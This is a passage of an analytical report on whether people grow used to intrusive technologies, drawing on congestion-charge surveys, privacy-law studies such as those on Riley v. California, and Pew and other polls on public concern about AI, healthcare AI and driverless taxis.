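The text-message experiment lasted just over two weeks, and most of the others took less than a day, whereas people have used social media feeds for 20 years. Small effects could add up over that time. They could also level off, as the diminishing effect of each extra reading suggests, or partly wear off whenever people took a break.

The stakes were also low. Participants in the text-message study could earn up to $10 and lost nothing if an unnamed company misbehaved, whereas someone misidentified by a police camera has a personal reason to stay angry. Participants also gained nothing from the wrongdoing they read about. A phone's owner gets a quicker way to unlock it, which can offset much of their unease.

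These experiments did not include boycotts, lawsuits or leaks of company plans, or company responses such as apologies and discounts. Benefits to users would probably make objections fade faster than they did in the laboratory, while personal harm and organized opposition would probably slow the decline or reverse it. So it isn't clear whether the small effects in these experiments underestimate or overestimate how quickly people will get used to AI mediation.

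## Studies that measured attitudes before and after a change

Some researchers have questioned people before and after a real change, such as a new law or road charge, or while the people being studied lived with cameras at home. Attitudes often became more favorable after the change, but repeated exposure was only one possible reason and sometimes an unlikely one.

### The first days of a new rule

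In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin tested whether people think better of an unwelcome change as soon as it takes effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes the three field studies.

In San Francisco, Laurin used Facebook advertisements to recruit people around the start of a ban on selling plastic water bottles. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began were more positive about it than those who answered on the Tuesday before.

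In Ontario, smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where a new law was about to forbid it. Some answered again just before the law took effect, and their estimates hadn't changed. Others answered again just afterwards and said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had first reported. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories to make the law seem like less of a loss. But some may have been reluctant to admit to something that had just become illegal.

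The third study followed 621 Americans from December 2016 until just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Their attitudes to his presidency improved in the three days after he took office, even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the inauguration. The improvement didn't depend on whether people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of Trump, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*. That counts against learning as the explanation, although people can't always tell what has changed their minds.

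A few days is too short for habituation. Laurin's explanation is rationalization, which Hartzog and colleagues also included in their theory of privacy nicks. Once people feel stuck with something, they look for ways to feel better about it. On this account, rationalization begins when a change becomes real and doesn't require repeated contact with it.

Laurin concluded that polls about a proposed measure overestimate how much people will oppose it once it takes effect. The studies support this only for the first few days, and attitudes may have improved only slightly. In Gallup's polls, Trump's approval rating fell during his first year in office. British support for online age checks also appeared to fall in the week they began, though a change in the question explains part of that drop.

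### Congestion charges in Stockholm

Stockholm has a much longer record. The city's mayor had promised not to charge drivers for entering the center, but the Green party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. The trial began in January 2006. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The figures exclude undecided respondents.

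| Survey | Situation | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge permanent | 68% |

The surveys are repeated cross-sections, and the later ones covered a smaller area. Eliasson found that support was only about three points higher in the city than in the surrounding county, so the change in area can't explain much of the rise. The starting year matters more. Support doubled from 2005 to 2011, but the 2005 survey came at the height of an angry public debate. Measured from 2004, the rise is 25 points instead of 34.

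The obvious explanation for the rise in support is that people experienced the benefits. Car traffic into and out of the center fell by about a fifth almost immediately, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%. The share of newspaper articles positive about the charge rose from 3% to 42%. If this is why opinion changed, Stockholm's residents learned from experience, and its government was right to take their increased support seriously.

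Eliasson's surveys give only limited support to that explanation. People who believed the charge reduced congestion were always more likely to support it. But belief in its benefits rose only a little when the trial began, and stayed level between 2006 and 2007 while support rose by another 12 points. By 2010, belief had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level. Support also more than tripled from its lowest level among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion. Among car owners who often paid the charge, support rose from 15% to 53%.

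However, people can benefit from something without knowing it. Eliasson calculated that drivers had not noticed about three-quarters of the reduction in their own car trips. Someone who had changed jobs or moved house since 2005 would also have no comparable earlier commute. So a driver might enjoy the emptier roads, tell a pollster that the charge had achieved nothing, and still feel less inclined to vote against it.

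The timing also makes familiarity a weaker explanation. The city suspended the charge before the September 2006 referendum and brought it back about a year later. Support kept rising between the surveys of April 2006 and December 2007, even though the charge was not in force for more than half that time. A better explanation may be that people changed their minds because the political dispute was over. A narrow majority had voted for the charge, the parties that had opposed it agreed to respect the result, and the region secured the revenue for a new bypass.

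### Status quo bias

Eliasson's other suggestion is status quo bias, a preference for an arrangement because it is already in place. It can arise because people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it.

Suppose a driver feels losses twice as strongly as gains, and a charge of 20 kronor would save the driver time worth 15. Before the charge begins, the driver weighs a loss that feels like 40 against a gain of 15, and votes against it. Once the charge is in place, abolishing it would return the 20 kronor, but losing the saved time would feel like a loss of 30, so the driver votes to keep it. The cost and benefit are the same and the driver knew both from the start, so the vote changes only because the reference point has moved.

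A study of Gothenburg, where a similar charge began in January 2013, offers better evidence because its postal survey had one wave before the charge and one after. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014) estimated how much each of several causes contributed to the improvement in opinion. They concluded that status quo bias was the main cause and that none of the improvement came from benefits exceeding people's expectations. Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons Learned from the Implementation in Gothenburg* (2017) adds that attitudes improved both among commuters who changed how they traveled and among those who kept driving and paid. The charge did not change affected commuters' satisfaction with their travel.

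So in Gothenburg at least, people came to accept the charge for some reason other than finding it better than expected. It is less clear that the reason was status quo bias, because a survey that rules out changed beliefs about costs and benefits could still leave habituation or resignation as explanations.

People who prefer the status quo also have a reason to object to the next change. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support in the two cities declined slightly after a revision of their systems. Stockholm's plans included higher charges and a new toll on the western bypass. People who had accepted the old arrangement apparently judged the new one against it, much as the simple model of concern predicts.

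### New York's first six months

In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan at peak times. The Association for Psychological Science had predicted, based on Laurin's work, that drivers would come to view the charge at least slightly more favorably.

Siena College's statewide polls fit that prediction only loosely. In December 2024, 29% of voters supported the charge and 51% opposed it (NY1, 2025). In March 2025, 33% wanted to keep it and 40% wanted to abolish it. Those shares were 39% and 41% in May, then 37% and 44% in June (Siena College, 2025). Among voters who took a side, support rose from 36% in December to 45% in March and 49% in May, then fell to 46% in June.

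Most of the rise came between December and March, when the question also changed from whether people supported the charge to whether it should remain. Someone can dislike a charge and still think abolishing it would be a nuisance. A government that asks only whether a charge should remain will tend to report more support, even if nobody has changed their mind.

The benefits in New York were also less obvious than in Stockholm. Over the first year, 8% to 14% fewer vehicles entered the zone each day, according to the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026). But taxi and ride-hailing trips within the zone were only slightly faster, averaging 8.50 miles an hour instead of 8.45.

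### Forgetting an earlier opinion

The Stockholm surveys also show why it is risky to ask people whether they have changed their minds. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but in 2007 only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. The share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points between the 2005 and 2006 surveys, so the real change was larger than the 2007 answers suggested, and many people had apparently forgotten their earlier views.

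If a regulator only asks people whether they have got used to face recognition, they may say they never minded it, and they could be sincere but wrong. Only a record of what they said at the time can show whether they minded, so the first survey has to be done before the technology is introduced.

### Cameras in the home

The Helsinki Privacy Experiment studied surveillance of private life, which a road charge does not involve. Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras and microphones in ten Finnish homes and logged what people did on their computers, phones and televisions. The twelve participants filled in questionnaires every month and gave interviews after six and twelve months.

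*Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012) reports that all but one of the participants felt annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger. Their distress was not comparable to depression on a standard scale. One household left after six months because its members found the loss of privacy unbearable.

The others' concerns leveled off after about three months. They had partly got used to the surveillance, which the researchers attribute to the ways participants had found to avoid it. Almost all changed their behavior to control what the system recorded. Some hid activities from the sensors, and others did them outside the home. An unexpected social event could easily disrupt these arrangements.

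Participants could tolerate the system because they had given up doing some things in front of it. In the terms of the simple model, they had reduced the intrusion, *x*, at least as much as they had moved their reference point. A survey that measured only worry would have missed this. People who have stopped complaining about AI mediation may likewise have stopped sending certain messages or going to certain places, and a regulator would have to ask about that separately.

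Participants kept hiding some things that an outsider might not expect. They strongly disliked cameras recording nudity and sex, but to the researchers' surprise, computer logging disturbed them as much as the cameras did. Logging took away the anonymity of their online conversations. A regulator who judged intrusiveness by how visible a device is would have underestimated the software.

Twelve people are too few to estimate how common any of these reactions is, and there was no comparison group. All twelve had volunteered through an internet advertisement. People who agree to have cameras in their homes are presumably more tolerant of surveillance than most, and those who stayed after the first six months may be more tolerant still, so the public might adapt less easily. On the other hand, participants knew that researchers were watching and that the experiment would end, neither of which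 is true of ordinary commercial or police surveillance.

### How fast a reference point moves

Three months is much faster than the shift in Twitter posts about weather, where Moore and colleagues found reference points two to eight years old. In the simple model, a lag of about five years means closing about a fifth of the gap each year (*a* = 0.2).

A gradual change is easy to miss. If summers warm by 0.03°C a year, they will be 1.5°C warmer after 50 years. But someone who always compares the present summer with the one five years earlier will be comparing it with one that was only 0.15°C cooler.

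People may adapt to surveillance and to weather at different speeds, but in both studies the visible reaction stopped growing or faded while some of the discomfort remained.

### The test of a "reasonable expectation of privacy"

In the United States, what people have grown used to can affect what the police may legally do. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Under a test from *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 Supreme Court case, surveillance counts as a search if it intrudes on a person's actual expectation of privacy and society is prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. The police then need a warrant unless an exception applies. If the surveillance intrudes on no such expectation, they don't need one.

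Lawyers have long complained that this test is circular. If people expect whatever privacy the courts have granted them, a court that consults their expectations learns only what courts have already said. A government could also expand surveillance gradually, wait for people to stop expecting privacy, and then argue that it no longer needs a warrant.

The Supreme Court considered an extreme version of this problem in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The Court decided that police hadn't needed a warrant to record the numbers dialed from a robbery suspect's home. In a footnote, it imagined the government announcing on national television that it would enter homes without warrants, after which people might no longer expect privacy there. The Court wrote that if influences "alien to well-recognized Fourth Amendment freedoms" had "conditioned" people's expectations, those expectations "could play no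 meaningful role" in deciding what the amendment protects, and that judges should instead ask what privacy people ought to have.

This is an unusually direct answer to when officials should disregard public expectations, but it is hard to apply to gradual change. Nobody announces such a change, and the conditioning may come from a company whose product people chose to buy. A judge would have to decide, with little guidance from the footnote, whether years of unlocking a phone by face are an "alien" influence on what people expect from a police camera.

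### Before and after *Riley v. California*

The circularity objection depends on the factual claim that expectations follow the law. Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested this claim using *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously on June 25, 2014, that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was clear, surprising and widely reported, so it was a good test of whether expectations would change.

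Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed about 700 American adults two weeks before the ruling and 750 a week after it, then about 1,400 a year later and 1,300 a year after that. Each survey used a fresh sample. Respondents imagined that someone had been arrested and considered eight ways of searching the person's phone, such as reading Facebook messages, and eight physical searches, such as opening packages in a car. For each, they said whether the arrested person would reasonably expect the police to do it, and whether the police would need a warrant. The table gives the average share of searches that people thought required a warrant.

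| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone searches, everyone | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Phone searches, had heard of *Riley* | | 77% | 63% | 62% |
| Phone searches, had not heard | | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| Physical searches, everyone | 48% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

The increase after a week came from the 40% who said they had heard of the *Riley* ruling. A year later the increase had disappeared, and only 21% said they had heard of it. Answers about what people would expect the police to do followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average expectation of privacy in a phone went from 2.79 to 3.00, then back to 2.74 and 2.78.

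The brief rise looks real. People who follow the news may have expected more privacy to begin with, which could make the ruling seem more influential than it was. But if that were the whole explanation, people who hadn't heard of the ruling would have scored below the average from before it, and they didn't. Judging by the margins of error, the surveys could have missed a lasting rise of up to about four points, but probably not a larger one.

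At the end of the three later surveys, Kugler and Strahilevitz told respondents what the Court had decided and repeated the questions about phones. Among people who hadn't heard of *Riley*, the share of searches thought to need a warrant rose from 67% to 84%. Respondents may have repeated what they had just read. Outside the survey, the ruling's effect was small and disappeared within a year, but an experimenter who had used only this method would have concluded that rulings strongly shape expectations. The same caution applies to polls that explain the benefits of face recognition before asking about support.

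Kugler and Strahilevitz had a stake in the result because they had already argued that courts should use surveys to decide what privacy people expect, and circularity would undermine that proposal. They acknowledge that the main limit of their test is that *Riley* increased privacy, while the footnote in *Smith* concerns a government that takes it away. People might react differently to losing privacy, but Kugler and Strahilevitz assume that people wouldn't until somebody tests it.

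### Thirty years of opinion about police methods

Tonja Jacobi and Christopher Jaeger looked for circularity over a longer period. They asked people to rate 20 police methods from 0 (not at all intrusive) to 100 (extremely intrusive). Fifteen of the methods came from a 1993 study by Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher, and courts had not materially changed how they treated those 15 since then.

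*Katz's Imperfect Circle* (Jacobi and Jaeger, 2024), a conference presentation of the results, reports that most ratings of intrusiveness had risen by 2023. The rating for looking through bank records rose from about 72 to 86, and the rating for following a pedestrian in a police car rose from 33 to 59. The ratings also showed no significant relationship to the Supreme Court's rulings. If people gradually came to expect what courts allow, the methods the Court had approved should have seemed less intrusive over time.

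However, the presentation reports a small sample of 118 adults, all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The 1993 respondents must have been recruited elsewhere, so part of the general rise could reflect who was asked. The ranking of the methods is safer evidence than their level, and it stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two years.

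In the published article, *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) also conclude that people tend to see police use of new technologies as especially invasive. The presentation's figures support this only weakly. The five new methods averaged 74.5, compared with 68.8 for the 15 older ones. But the highest-rated of the five was a hidden microphone on somebody's office desk, which is not a new idea. Without it, the average for the new methods falls to 70.9. Smart glasses that identify people by face recognition scored 60.9, below the average for the older methods.

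In a second study, the same 118 people judged whether there was a reasonable expectation of privacy in information that various new devices store. Before each answer, they read what share of society believed there was. They expected more privacy when that share was a majority than when it was 23%. A majority of 51% had about as much influence as one of 89%.

This suggests another kind of circularity, in which published polls influence later ones. If a government announces that most people support police face recognition, some people who hear it may adjust their view of what is reasonable. But participants answered immediately after reading the figure, as did those whom Kugler and Strahilevitz told about *Riley*. Real news of a poll may have a much smaller effect that soon wears off.

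### Rulings and daily exposure

Both projects are good evidence that Americans don't learn from the Supreme Court what privacy to expect. They are much weaker evidence about habituation, because few people experience a ruling's effects directly. Most never have the police search their phones, and those who read about *Riley* in 2014 probably didn't think about it every day afterwards. By contrast, someone who unlocks a phone by face or scrolls through a ranked feed uses the technology many times a day.

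Kugler and Strahilevitz similarly distinguish between strong and weak versions of circularity. In the strong version, a well-publicized decision quickly changes what people expect. In the weak version, expectations change over years or decades as the decision alters what the police do and what people see on television. They think their results cast doubt on both versions, but they can't rule out the weak one. One reason they don't worry about it is that the public never sees most police searches, and people can't become accustomed to something they never encounter. By the same reasoning, people could become accustomed to AI mediation that they do encounter.

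Kugler and Strahilevitz's own surveys contain slight evidence of slow change. They also asked about eight other kinds of surveillance, and expectations of privacy fell significantly for three. The average fell from 4.03 in 2014 to 3.75 in 2016 for police switching on a laptop's webcam remotely, and from 2.67 to 2.47 for face recognition at a public sporting event. It also fell for emails obtained from an internet provider. Kugler and Strahilevitz point out that *Riley* can't have caused this, since the ruling favored privacy. The cause might have been habituation, resignation, or fear of terrorism after the attacks of 2015 and 2016. But a general drift toward tolerance should also have lowered expectations about park cameras and location tracking, which did not change significantly.

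The one clear exception in Jacobi and Jaeger's survey was being questioned by police on a public sidewalk for ten minutes, the only older method that people found significantly less intrusive in 2023 than in 1993. Its rating fell from 70 to 46. Jacobi and Jaeger suggest that a court ruling may have caused the drop, or that people had become inured to the practice. The ruling they have in mind, *Terry v. Ohio*, dates from 1968, so it can't easily explain a change after 1993. Street stops are also among the most visible things the police do, and they drew a great deal of news coverage in those years. The drop is what we would expect from habituation, but it is a single item in a small survey.

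Kugler and Strahilevitz add that if expectations do change over a generation, the change is to the public's credit, because people are responding to a changed world. The same could be said of Pauly's fisheries scientists, who had lost sight of how many fish there used to be.

*Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* is more critical of gradual change. Judges often wait for social norms around a new technology to settle before deciding whether the Fourth Amendment limits it. The article argues that this lets companies shape the norms in the meantime, through products that encourage people to share more and worry less. It also describes "surveillance creep", in which the authorities put familiar equipment to a new use. Once a city has traffic cameras, for example, it can more easily collect images of passers-by for face recognition, and courts tend to treat the new use as a harmless extension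 of the old one.

This conflicts less with Kugler and Strahilevitz than it seems, because the article defines norms as accepted practices and explicitly excludes the attitudes that surveys measure. Practices can change while attitudes stay the same. For example, a city could turn its traffic cameras into face scanners even if its residents gave pollsters the same answers about privacy as ten years earlier.

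## Surveys of public opinion about AI as its use has grown

Americans use AI much more than they did a few years ago, and they worry about it more. Pew Research Center has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The results below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The last four columns show the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

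| Survey | More excited | Both equally | More concerned | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| Dec. 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| Aug. 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| Aug. 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
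| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

More Americans are using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on an Elon University survey in which 65% of American adults had used one in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

Concern in Pew's surveys went from 50% to 52% over that period, which is no real change, but it should have fallen if familiarity reliably brought acceptance.

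### When concern rose, and among whom

Almost all of the national rise in concern about AI came between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that the share of people concerned has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, with a margin of error of 1.8 points in the latest survey. Concern therefore jumped when generative AI became widely known and did not fall as more people used it.

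The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they did. The change in wording can't account for the jump, which came after Pew had adopted the current version.

National concern about AI has held steady since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

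Generational replacement can't explain much of either change. About a quarter of the people under 30 in 2026 had been too young for the 2023 survey. If the other three-quarters had stayed at 42%, 94% of the newcomers would have had to be mainly concerned to bring the group to 55%, so many young adults must have changed their minds. About a fifth of the 50–64 group had come up from the group below, where 48% were concerned in 2023. That would lower the older group's figure by about two points, but it fell by twelve.

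The fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 looks the most like habituation of anything in the series. It was gradual, and people moved to feeling equally concerned and excited, while the share who were mainly excited rose only from 7% to 8%. But they might also have become less concerned because they learned something reassuring, and estimates for a single age group are less precise than the national ones.

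Young people's views are harder to explain if people accept whatever they grow up with. Young people have taken to AI more than most. In the Elon survey, 36% of users under 30 had built their own AI agent, compared with 20% of all users. But they were the least concerned age group in 2021, and they are now about as concerned as the rest.

### Why this doesn't refute habituation

People can habituate only to something that stays much the same, and AI has kept changing. Pew's 2021 question used the example of software that recognizes speech or pictures. Someone who answered in 2026 may have been thinking of a chatbot that writes a child's homework, or an agent that does an office job. In the app experiment, shifting warnings kept students more alert, and AI has changed far more than those warnings did.

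In the simple model of concern, concern stays at a ceiling when intrusion increases in steady steps. A flat line at about 51% could therefore mean that people are continually adapting to a technology that keeps changing, or equally that they aren't adapting at all, so the series isn't evidence for or against habituation.

It isn't clear how much more familiar AI feels. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people how often they thought they interacted with it. The share answering "several times a day" or more was 28% in December 2022, 22% in February 2024 and 31% in June 2025. The overall rise was small, although chatbots went from a novelty to an everyday tool over that period. Some people may not count a ranked feed or a spam filter as AI, and others may have started counting them only recently.

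Fear of losing work also grew. The share of Americans who expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. A comparison of the two questions suggests that this fear explains much of the pattern by age.

| Change from 2024 to 2026, in points | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| Ages 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
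| Ages 65+ | +5 | 0 |
| Ages 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The two columns put the age groups in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24 with four groups. This doesn't prove that job fears caused the rest, since something else about being young in 2026 could have raised both. But the explanation is plausible, because people starting their careers have the most to lose if employers stop hiring beginners. Using a chatbot every day wouldn't calm that fear, and might well make it worse, because they can see how much of the work it can do.

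Politics probably matters too. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap is wider on the pace of development. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. Having a Republican president who is friendly to the industry may partly explain the gap, much as the change of president seems to have affected worries about government data.

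### How much depends on the question

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with randomly recruited respondents. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap varied widely. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose, leaving only 9% mainly excited. When Quinnipiac University asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm. Either 9% or 34% could therefore be accurately reported as the share of Americans who are positive about AI.

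Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

International surveys show the same problem on a larger scale. In September 2026, Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries, less than a week apart, and the headlines conflicted. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes pessimism about jobs and inequality, and growing concern in some places. But *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that adults were more often positive than negative about AI in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries.

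People can like AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide, and that often the same people feel both. A rise in nervousness therefore needn't mean a loss of support.

Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) similarly notes high levels of worry in Western countries. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries had found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI. So across countries, having heard more about AI tends to go with worrying more, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity simply reduced worry.

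South Korea is one exception. Pew Research Center reports that in that earlier survey, about half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. South Korea is also wealthy and used to new technology, so those two factors alone don't explain Americans' concern.

### Particular uses

People may dislike "AI" in general but be comfortable with most of what it does for them. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey offers a way to check this. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* describes seven scenarios in which someone finds out only afterwards that AI was involved.

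| What AI turned out to have done | More negative | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Helped write a candidate's speech they liked | 71% | 25% |
| Would decide on their loan | 57% | 35% |
| Written a news article that informed them | 56% | 36% |
| Made a painting they liked | 49% | 48% |
| Recommended a promising treatment | 45% | 41% |
| Answered them as customer service | 41% | 53% |
| Created a song they liked | 38% | 58% |

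In the same survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in general. That figure is a poor guide to reactions to any of the seven scenarios. Objection to AI in political speeches was about 20 points higher, and objection to AI songs was 12 points lower. But no scenario drew more positive reactions than negative ones, and even for medical treatment, the most popular use, only 13% would feel better about it.

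Familiarity doesn't explain very well why people object to some uses of AI more than others. Over half wouldn't mind AI in customer service, possibly because many people have dealt with chatbots there for years. But most would think worse of a loan decided by AI, even though lenders have used automated credit scores for decades. The stakes seem to matter more, as does whether the person was relying on a human to mean what they said.

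Younger people were less concerned about AI in general than older people, but more likely to object to AI-made art. In June 2025, 47% of people under 30 were concerned about AI in general, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. But 53% of the under-30s said they would like a song less if they learned that AI had made it, compared with 26% of the older group. For a painting, the figures were 66% and 36%.

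This result also fits poorly with the theory of generational baselines. Today's young adults grew up with widespread Auto-Tune, yet they object most to a machine making the song. They may accept altering a performance but not replacing the performer. Or they may know more young artists who expect to lose work. All the respondents were guessing how they would react, and someone who says they'd like a song less might keep playing it.

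### AI in healthcare

Healthcare is the best area for comparing use and opinion, because doctors have adopted AI quickly and Pew asked similar questions before and after.

In an American Medical Association survey in early 2026, 72% of doctors used AI for at least one purpose, nearly twice the share in 2023 (Healthcare Dive). In December 2022, before most of that growth, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments, and 39% said they would be comfortable (IT-Online). Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% were still uncomfortable in June 2026 and 30% were comfortable.

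The drop from 39% to 30% may not be real. A tenth of respondents gave neither answer in 2026, compared with about 1% in 2022, which suggests that Pew had added a "not sure" option. Among those who took a side, the comfortable share fell from 39% to 33%. Either way, there is no sign that doctors' growing use of AI made patients more comfortable with it. This is a weak test of the effect of exposure, though, because much of that use is in writing notes and summaries, which many patients wouldn't have known about.

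Another survey found a clearer decline. The share of adults open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026, according to Becker's Physician Leadership, and the share who thought it could make healthcare more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Yet 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. Some people evidently trust a chatbot they consult more than one their doctor consults. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because they can choose when to ask their own chatbot and can ignore its answers.

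Americans overall are almost evenly divided on whether AI will improve patients' health, and their views have hardly changed since 2022. But opinion is again split by age. The share of under-30s who expect worse health rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of over-65s who expect better health rose by eight points to 42%. Views differ even more by income, with 55% of upper-income adults expecting better health from AI, compared with 25% of lower-income adults.

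When Yam and colleagues asked about separate tasks, many people were open to AI. For translation, 78% would accept it, although most of them wanted a human to do a final review. For deciding insurance claims, 46% wanted AI to have no part and only 5% would let it decide alone. A general question therefore misses both comfort with particular uses and some firm refusals, which are more useful to a health regulator than the general figure of 60%.

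In the same survey, 81% thought a provider should tell them if AI was helping to make a diagnosis, and 56% wanted to be told even if it was only scheduling an appointment (Pew Research Center). Few people are likely to fear harm from scheduling software, so the wish to be told must partly have another cause.

### Concern about other people

In autumn 2026, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

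People learn little about any of this from using a chatbot every day. Someone can find that it plans holidays well and still have no idea whether its makers are honest or whether criminals will use it to write viruses. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A year of good experiences with current models is little evidence for or against that fear.

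In the Elon survey, users of large language models were more positive about AI's effects on themselves than the public was about its effects on other people. Among users, 42% said that AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8% said that it had made it worse. Among all adults, 55% were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, and 69% thought AI would weaken the bonds between people. This may be a case of the "third-person effect", long known to communication researchers, in which people believe that media influence others more than themselves.

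The worry may still be justified, because users may have described themselves too favorably. In the same survey, 51% said they had felt lazy or felt they were taking shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% said they were growing too dependent on the tools for answers. Rainie and Anderson did not test anyone's thinking, so users may have been right about everyone else and wrong about themselves.

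People remain wary in practice of using AI for some purposes. Labow found that only 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the November 2026 elections, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. This is consistent with the dislike of AI in political speeches.

### Does experience change minds, or do the keen adopt first?

People who use AI are often more favorable to it than people who don't. This is the evidence most often given for the view that experience with AI makes people like it more, but it is weak, because people who already like the idea of AI will try it first.

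A hypothetical example, in which only the total numbers of users come from the Elon survey, shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose that 50 of 100 people approve of AI, 50 don't, and none of them ever changes their mind. In early 2025, the users are 40 people who approve and 12 who don't, or 52 in total. A year later, they are 43 who approve and 22 who don't, or 65 in total.

| | Approval among users | Approval among non-users | Approval overall |
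|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (52 users) | 77% | 21% | 50% |
| May 2026 (65 users) | 66% | 20% | 50% |

Nobody's opinion changed, so a pollster would be wrong to conclude from the gap of more than 45 points in each row that using AI makes people like it. It would also be wrong to conclude that using AI puts people off because approval among users is 11 points lower in the second row.

In the panel study *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (2024), the marketing researcher Athina Polyportis surveyed the same 222 Dutch students about ChatGPT twice, eight months apart. Their use fell between the surveys. Changes in how much they trusted ChatGPT, how creepy they found it and how much control they felt they had over using it all helped predict the changes in their use, so opinion and use moved together within the same person. But with two surveys it's hard to say which changed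 first, and ChatGPT was new to students in 2023, so some of its appeal was bound to wear off.

Driverless taxis are the clearest case in which experience with AI seems to have won people over. The market research company J.D. Power reported in 2024 that 76% of people who had ridden in one had confidence in fully automated vehicles, compared with 20% of people who hadn't. But nervous people tend not to order driverless taxis, so part of this gap may have existed before the riders took their first ride.

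GrowSF, a political group in San Francisco, found that 44% of the city's voters supported driverless taxis there in September 2023, and 67% in July 2025. Both samples included voters who had never taken a ride, so the polls avoid the problem of surveying only riders. GrowSF favors the cars, so its polls deserve some caution, but a 23-point rise is hard to attribute to its bias if it asked the question the same way both times.

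Habituation is a plausible reason, because people in San Francisco see the cars constantly, but there are at least two others. Residents may have learned that most of the cars drove carefully. Support may also have risen because Cruise, one of the two main operators, left the city. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company never brought its driverless taxis back to San Francisco. Part of the rise in support may therefore have come from removing the operator that people had most reason to fear, rather than from people getting used to the cars.

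Across the United States, where far fewer people had encountered a driverless car, the AAA motoring organization found no steady trend. The share of drivers afraid to ride in one rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then fell to 61% in 2025. In Britain, driverless cars were the only use of AI in NatCen's surveys about which concern had not risen.

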